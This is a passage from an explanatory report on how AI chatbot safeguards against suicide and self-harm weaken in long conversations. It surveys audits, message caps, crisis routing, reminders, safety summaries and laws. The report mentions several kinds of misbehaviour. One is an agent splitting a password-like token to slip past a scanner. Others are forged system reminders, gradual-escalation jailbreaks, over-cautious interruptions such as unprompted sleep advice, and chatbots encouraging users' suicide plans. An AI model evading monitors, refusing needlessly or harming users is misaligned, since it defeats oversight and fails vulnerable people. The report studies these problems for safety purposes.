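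Another approach gives the simulated person a more stable mind. *SimAI* (2026) represents a patient as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with links showing which ones trigger or reinforce others. Each turn of the conversation activates part of the network, and the language model writes the patient's next message from that part. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those of comparison systems. This stability may matter most in long conversations, where a model that improvises has more chances to contradict itself.

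No set of profiles covers everyone. VERA-MH's personas mostly reflect people in the United States, and its conversations are in English. Cheng and colleagues tested in English and Chinese and found significantly more breaches in Chinese. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because simulated users can't capture the full variety of real patients. The true risk may not be higher, however, because SIM-VAIL's simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, which most real users don't try to do.

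### The model alone and the product around it

Most audits reach the chatbot through its programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and collect the reply, so auditors can run thousands of controlled conversations. But the company's app adds its own system prompt and may save memories, filter replies, show a helpline banner or pass the conversation to a different model. SIM-VAIL tested models through the API without these features. VERA-MH deliberately ignores pop-ups and any handover to human staff, and starts every conversation without memory of earlier ones.

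Tests that leave out a product's banners and filters can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is, but saved memories or a system prompt that encourages closeness could make the product more dangerous than the model alone.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI tested two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots through their public chat interfaces. On Character.AI they tested three characters. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of chatbot or character, person and stage, 960 in total. GPT-5.4 labelled each reply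 for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or turning the user away from other people.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

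The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model and did about equally badly, so a friendly character did not protect users. Grok, a general chatbot, did as badly as the companion apps. It fully recognised the crisis in 85 percent of its conversations but still often gave harmful replies. Liao and colleagues conclude that recognition and warmth do not guarantee safe replies, as the experiments on detecting suicidal statements also suggested.

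The two stages had the same number of turns, so the difference comes from content, not length. When the person had a plan, the share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23.3 to 10 percent for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65 to 100 percent for Grok. Replika's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6 to 18.

These results describe how each product would have responded to a user between May and July 2026, but not why. Liao and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without a company's system prompt, and they say they can't separate the effects of training from those of product design. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly. A reply that contains several kinds of harm can also be counted several times.

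Teenagers make up a disproportionate share of Character.AI's users. For the two teenagers who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general chatbots. Stanford and Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, had already reported in November 2025 that chatbots did worse in longer conversations with teenagers. Longer conversations usually contain more disclosures too, so findings like this are clearer evidence of the danger to teenagers than of its cause.

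### What 20,000 real conversations showed

Simulations show what can go wrong with a particular kind of user, but not how often it goes wrong. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at how often, using conversations between real people and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, so the study is largely a company's audit of its own product.

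Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The model itself should respond with crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model screened them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's classifier had missed.

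The search flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had caught 456 of them, and clinicians confirmed 80 cases of risk among the other 344. The model had given crisis resources in 77 of those cases. The other three involved self-harm. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session, and another promised to contact someone but received no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third case, Ash calmed the user without naming any resource, though it had named one a week earlier and did so again three days later.

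Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or three in 800. The 800 include many false alarms, so the rate for people at risk is higher. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the model failed in 3.75 percent. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to check for risks that the search had overlooked. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with so few cases the true success rate could still be as low as about 54 percent.

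Conversation history can help a safeguard recognise risk. One user explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of danger, and later sent messages written only in that code. The classifier missed these messages, but the model interpreted them using the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

The low rates do not contradict the 88 percent reported by Cheng and colleagues. Most Ash users weren't in crisis, nobody had told them to provoke a failure, and the audit measured only whether they had received crisis resources, not false reassurance, support for a delusion or emotional dependence. The paper requires at least three messages per conversation but does not report how long the conversations were or whether safety changed as they went on. The users had also agreed to share their data for research and may differ from those who refused. The audit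 therefore shows how one product handled suicide risk but provides almost no evidence about the effect of conversation length.

### Why simulated conversations are short

Most of these audits end long before the conversations in the lawsuits would have.

| Audit | Simulated people | Longest conversation | What the results show about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 | 10 exchanges | a score for every exchange |
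| Cheng and colleagues | 50 | 20 exchanges | the exchange of the first breach |
| Liao and colleagues | 6, in two stages | 20 turns | totals per conversation |
| Belli and colleagues | 100 | 30 turns | one set of ratings per conversation |

Red teams limit the length of simulated conversations for practical reasons. Liao and colleagues tried 10 to 30 turns and found that most conversations had "converged" by about 15, so they settled on 20 to go a little further. The convergence may reflect the simulator as much as the chatbot. A model working from a one-page description of a person may run out of new things to say after 15 turns, while a real person has new experiences to talk about each day. Audits that end at the first failure also tend to be short, because a simulated user told to provoke a failure often succeeds early.

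Cost is another reason. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot costs about $220, with two conversations of up to 30 turns for each of the 100 personas. At 300 turns, the same test could cost up to about $22,000, a hundred times as much, because the text a model has to process grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

Even 30 turns are few compared with real use by people who came to harm. Adam Raine's family alleges that his chats spanned seven months. The chat logs of the 19 people who reported harm average about 20,600 messages per person, which is more than 500 times the length of a simulated conversation of 20 exchanges, or 40 messages.

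Short audits can still detect safeguards that fail quickly. Salmani and Lewis found that when a simulated user pursued a harmful aim, most of the decline came in the first six replies. Short audits would miss a slower effect. Moore and colleagues estimated in *DelusionEval* that 100 extra messages raise delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. If the effect is even across messages, ten exchanges add less than one point, too little for an audit of this size to distinguish from chance. The steep rise in SIM-VAIL is therefore more likely to come from the simulated user's escalation and the chatbot's recent replies than from the length of the text.

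### Ways to reach greater length

A tester can skip the early part of a conversation by giving the model a prepared history. Nicholls and colleagues did this with Lee's 116 turns, and Anthropic does it in its recovery test. In *DelusionEval*, the history comes from real users' chats. Later turns follow the original conversation and leave out the model's new replies, so a model's answers never affect the rest of the conversation.

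Real histories are also difficult to share. Moore and colleagues kept their main passages to 20 messages because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, which also cost more to test. Outside researchers therefore can't easily repeat the test on the long histories, which matter most for studying the effects of length.

A fixed script avoids the privacy problem of using real users' conversations. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gave 15 models the same 30 messages, each representing one day in the life of a person sliding into psychosis. Because every model receives the same messages, any difference between the conversations comes from the models' replies. Four people evaluated the conversations, and the models' behavior followed four different patterns over the 30 messages. The story covers a month, but each model reads only the 30 messages and its own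 replies. The script therefore tests how models handle a gradual change in content, but does little to test how they handle the volume of text that a heavy user produces in a month.

A tester could combine a prepared history with an adaptive user, for example by loading 200 messages and then letting a simulated patient continue for ten exchanges. Repeating the test after 200 harmless messages, and again with no prior messages, would separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, as in the controlled comparisons of harmful requests. None of the audits described here includes all three conditions.

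Through the API, the tester decides which earlier messages the model receives, including the chatbot's replies. In a consumer app, the chatbot writes its own replies, so the tester must hold the whole conversation. Testing months of use with saved memories would mean chatting from the same account day after day, and the company may replace the model before the test ends.

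## What developers have changed to protect long conversations

The oldest fix for problems in long conversations is to limit their length. Microsoft did this with its Bing search chatbot in February 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken. Most later fixes let the conversation continue and change something else, such as which model answers, what instructions it receives or who is told about a crisis.

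### Capping the number of messages

About a week after opening the new Bing to a limited group of testers, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the chatbot could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. GeekWire reported that, at about the same time, a New York Times columnist described a conversation with the chatbot that had unsettled him so much he couldn't sleep.

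In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced a cap of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Microsoft expected little inconvenience because most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages.

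Users objected, and Microsoft loosened the cap within days. Microsoft admitted in *The new Bing and Edge* that its internal testing would not typically produce such long sessions. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and added a counter showing users how many turns they had used. By the end of March the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day (Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023)). In April, Microsoft described the cap in *The new Bing* (2023) as a measure against "conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other approaches. None of these posts reports how much the cap reduced bad replies.

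In the earlier example of steadily rising risk, one conversation of 50 replies had an 81 percent chance of at least one unsafe reply. If a cap splits those replies into ten conversations of five, the chance across all ten falls to 45 percent. With a constant risk of 1 percent per reply, it would be 39 percent either way. The cap removes most of the risk added by weakening, but it cannot reduce the risk from exposure.

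A cap also has to be very short to help against a determined user. Salmani and Lewis found that the share of safe replies fell by about half within six replies, so a limit of 20 would have prevented little of that decline. Clearing the context also erases warning signs. If a user had mentioned suicidal thoughts before the reset, the model would have no record of them afterward. GPT-5.2 needed the earlier conversation to recognise that Lee, the fictional man with delusions, was in danger. Short sessions therefore suit a search engine better than a chatbot people confide in.

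### Detecting a crisis and changing the model

Anthropic says its crisis classifier on Claude.ai responds to users at risk, to fiction about suicide, and to people seeking advice for someone else. The helplines in its banner come from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. Because the website displays the banner, it can appear even when the model's reply is poor. The classifier still has to detect the danger, and Kalinich and colleagues found in their detection experiments that this gets harder as conversations grow.

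Common Sense Media, an outside tester, reported that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm or another emergency. But the group advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer them to someone else.

A week after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking. Reasoning models generate more intermediate text before they answer. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation. Signs of acute distress would trigger the switch to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected.

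OpenAI chose reasoning models for this because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. Its announcement did not include a comparison of how the two kinds of model perform late in a conversation. A reasoning model receives the same context, including any bad replies from the previous model, so it would need to recover from them. The router also has to recognise distress before it switches models, and in the simulated crises described earlier, many harmful replies came while the user was still hinting at distress.

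Routing takes away some of the user's choice, which can be annoying when the system reroutes a conversation by mistake. Anthropic uses a similar system for a different purpose, sending some queries about subjects such as cybersecurity from its Fable models to Opus 5. The company said that it tuned the system conservatively, so it sometimes catches harmless requests, and that the system triggers in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a comparable figure for conversations about distress.

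Developers can also improve the model itself. Anthropic published scores for three models on suicide and self-harm in December 2025:

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the single-message score rose by 1.4 points and the multi-turn score by 30. These tests leave out the system prompt, so the gain must come from the model. Anthropic thinks the scores rose partly because newer models are better at acknowledging what users believe without reinforcing it. The multi-turn test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids refusing too much, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of conversation length.

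Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back against users, but found that the pushback could feel excessive to them. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

### Breaks and people outside the chat

By September 2025, ChatGPT was reminding all users to take a break during long sessions. Users can ignore the reminder, and OpenAI has not published evidence that they stop when they see it. Someone who takes a break and returns to the same chat continues with the same history, including any harmful replies. The benefit would have to come from what the person does during the break, such as sleeping or talking to a friend.

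Claude has also told users to rest, though Anthropic did not plan this. For months, hundreds of people reported that Claude told them to go to sleep in the middle of a session, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*. Some users found this thoughtful, but others were annoyed, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. It told one user to sleep at 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the behavior "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Experts suggested that Claude was repeating patterns from its training data or reacting to a nearly full context window, but nobody outside the company could confirm either explanation. Advice to rest can be useful at three in the morning, but users will probably learn to ignore it if it comes at random times.

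Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, brings another person into the crisis. It works in several steps, which OpenAI describes as follows:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
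4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and contains no excerpts from the chat.

The alert can work even after the model's replies have deteriorated, because the reviewers do not rely on the model to report a problem. It also has a person decide how to respond to automatic flags like those that Adam Raine's family says never stopped a conversation. But the feature is for adults, and Raine was 16. Parents can receive alerts through OpenAI's parental controls only if they have linked their account to their child's. They can also turn off memory, which stops saved details from passing between chats.

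The feature covers only people who set it up before a crisis and have somebody to nominate. A very isolated user may not want to set it up and may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI has not reported how many people use it, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI introduced safety summaries on 14 May 2026 to help ChatGPT understand a new chat when the warning signs were in an old one. Alerts and banners do not do this. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and supplies them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to use the notes, for example to withhold details or calm the conversation down. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover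 and how long it should influence replies.

The notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They have a different purpose from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. For example, saving Raine's alleged description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline" in ordinary memory could make replies more intimate, whereas a safety note would record it as a reason for concern.

OpenAI also updated the model's training so that it would recognise risk that emerges within one conversation. It reported these gains in safe responses on test conversations that it had designed to be difficult:

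| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the scores before or after the change, so the percentages show little about how safe ChatGPT became. A relative gain of 50 percent would raise the share of safe replies to 60 percent if it had started at 40, or to 90 percent if it had started at 60.

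| Safe replies before | Safe replies after a 50% gain | Reduction in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | one eighth |
| 40% | 60% | one third |
| 60% | 90% | three quarters |

The missing scores also make it impossible to rank the gains in percentage points. Suppose the share of safe replies about harm to others started at 40 percent and rose by 52 percent, while the share about suicide started at 65 percent and rose by 39 percent. The first share would gain about 21 points and the second about 25, even though the second had the smaller percentage increase.

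If the 50 percent gain is relative, ChatGPT gave safe replies in at most two thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the update, because no score can exceed 100 percent. By the same reasoning, its old score for harm to others was at most 86 percent. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations, which would leave no room for gains this large. The May 2026 tests must have been much harder, or OpenAI must have scored them differently.

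OpenAI changed the training and added the summaries, but did not report how much each contributed to the gains. In the tests on one long conversation, the earlier messages were already in the context, so better training is the more likely cause there. OpenAI also did not report results for short conversations, so it is unclear whether the gap between short and long conversations became smaller.

OpenAI's checks on the notes themselves were more informative. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could affect replies in a user's later chats. A novelist who asked how a character might plan a killing could get more guarded replies the next day without knowing why. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without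 the notes. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it does not measure the effect on the few people whom a note describes wrongly. The announcement does not specify how long OpenAI keeps the notes or whether users can read and correct them.

### Repeating the instructions

Anthropic tries to keep Claude's instructions effective by repeating some of them. In January 2026, its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) explained that Anthropic sometimes adds a reminder to the end of the user's message in a long conversation to help Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms that the reminder was still in use in November. The reminder is close to the point where Claude begins its reply, whereas the system prompt is at the beginning of the context.

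The experiments by Kalinich and colleagues support the method. Restating the instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy on therapy transcripts, but much less on adversarial ones. Anthropic has not published the conversation length at which the reminder starts, or a comparison of Claude's replies with and without it.

Users have complained about the reminders. UX Magazine quotes one who wrote that every sufficiently long conversation turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, which made Claude "essentially" unusable for extended work. The magazine also describes Claude becoming critical after productive collaboration. This is an opinion article based on users' reports, so it can't show how common the problem is. But a reminder triggered by a conversation's length will also reach people who are editing a novel or debugging a program and show no sign of distress.

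A user can also try to deceive Claude by typing text that looks like a reminder. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be wary of such text in users' messages, and says it never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions.

The November prompt also contains rules against gradual escalation that were not in the January prompt for Opus 4.5. On weapons, Anthropic tells Claude to judge the "cumulative output of the conversation" and to stop even if each step seemed small. Claude should not treat help it has already given as permission to give more, or let an emotional appeal reverse a correct refusal. These rules quite directly address Crescendo and the tendency to continue after an earlier concession. But they are also instructions at the beginning of the context, so they may need the reminder to remain effective. Anthropic has not published a test of them.

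Safeguards can also weaken in long-running agents, which are models that carry out tasks for hours or days with little supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company's models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of work. Training one of them specifically to remember instructions kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. OpenAI also found that a model could take steps that looked harmless individually but together broke a rule. In one case, it split a password-like token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. The company therefore built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to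 be minor. It gave no rates, and the first version interrupted users more than necessary. These failures did not involve people in distress, but filters that check chat messages one at a time can also miss problems that only show across several messages.

### Ending the conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that Claude can also end a conversation when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when abuse or harmful requests persist after several attempts to redirect the user. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it is uncertain whether AI models have welfare that deserves protection, and mentioned safeguards as a secondary benefit. It instructed Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

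Ending a chat prevents a user from gradually weakening the model's safeguards in that chat, but the user can immediately open another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic kept the editing option so that people would not lose important conversations. Editing may even help an attacker, since Wei and colleagues found that a shortened history works better after a failed attempt.

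Claude seems to rarely use its ability to end conversations. When a reporter tried to provoke it, the model kept chatting, according to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*. One attempt is weak evidence of how often Claude uses the ability, but the result fits Anthropic's description of it as meant for extreme cases.

Outsiders can no longer easily check the rules for ending chats. The published system prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to give an abusive user one warning before ending the chat. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic had removed this instruction from the Fable 5.1 prompt. When Willison asked the model, it described detailed rules and attributed them to unpublished instructions. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but if this account is right,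 nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the exception for people at risk still applies.

### Limits for minors and legal duties

In October 2025, Character.AI went further than a warning or a cap, announcing that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The measure removes long conversations for the group that most worried the company's critics. However, a teenager who has become attached to a character may find the loss painful, and ending the chats abruptly does not in itself connect them with someone who can help.

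Any such limit depends on knowing who is under 18. Saltz and Leibowicz note that underage users can often misstate their age, and that stricter checks require more proof of identity. Anthropic doesn't allow people under 18 to use Claude.ai. Its classifiers flag accounts for review when users reveal that they are younger, and the company disables the accounts of users it confirms are underage. In December 2025 it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18. Teenagers who get past an age check may still receive the kind of harmful replies that Liao and colleagues found on companion apps.

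California has made some of these measures compulsory. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and publish it on their website. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue.

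New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

Neither law sets a standard for how well a safeguard must work after many messages, so a company could comply with a protocol that works well at the first reply and poorly at the hundredth. The three-hour interval between reminders is also long for a heavy user. Adam Raine allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, which would have brought only one reminder even in a single sitting. The duty to report gives California a way to collect figures that companies have so far chosen whether to publish, but the required reports cover the number of crisis referrals, not the replies that users received.

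### Over-caution, withdrawal and privacy

False alarms are unavoidable because crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 150 in every 100,000 weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that size, a detector that found 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 135 people at risk and about 1,000 others. Only about one in eight flagged people would be at risk.

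How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. A banner with a helpline number takes up only a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time, so a developer can use a sensitive detector. A message to a relative can cause alarm or embarrassment, so OpenAI has good reason to have people review every case first. Even a correct flag does not predict what a person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

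Caution can also make a chatbot less helpful to the people it is meant to protect. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, when a message is very likely to concern self-harm, Google's policy is for Gemini to direct the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Stopping there prevents a harmful reply later, but clinicians would consider a phone number alone inadequate support. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety has found that a "warm handoff", in which one provider personally connects the patient with the next, works much better than an electronic referral.

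Anthropic instructs Claude to remain supportive, but two of its other rules could have the opposite effect. In the November prompt, Anthropic advises that shorter replies are safer "if the conversation feels risky or off". If Claude applied this to a person in distress, it could withdraw in the way therapists observed in OLMo. Anthropic also tells Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis. A chatbot that followed this rule would lose marks in the VERA-MH audit, which rates chatbots partly on whether they ask about the risk. A common suicide prevention method taught to the public also begins with a direct question. The rule may still be sensible if a chatbot can't act on the answers, but Anthropic does not explain it.

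The prompt also tells Claude not to review the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it raises a concern about a user's mental health. Nicholls and colleagues had praised Claude Opus 4.5 for roughly the opposite, admitting to Lee that its earlier replies had fed his delusion. No evidence from real users supports either approach.

Safeguards that take more of a conversation into account intrude more on users' privacy. A filter that checks one message needs no record of the user, but safety summaries store sensitive facts about them, and Trusted Contact lets company staff examine their situation. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. They also report that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation or a visit from the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring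 self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. People who do not know or trust that policy may disclose less to ChatGPT, leaving its safeguards with fewer warning signs to detect.
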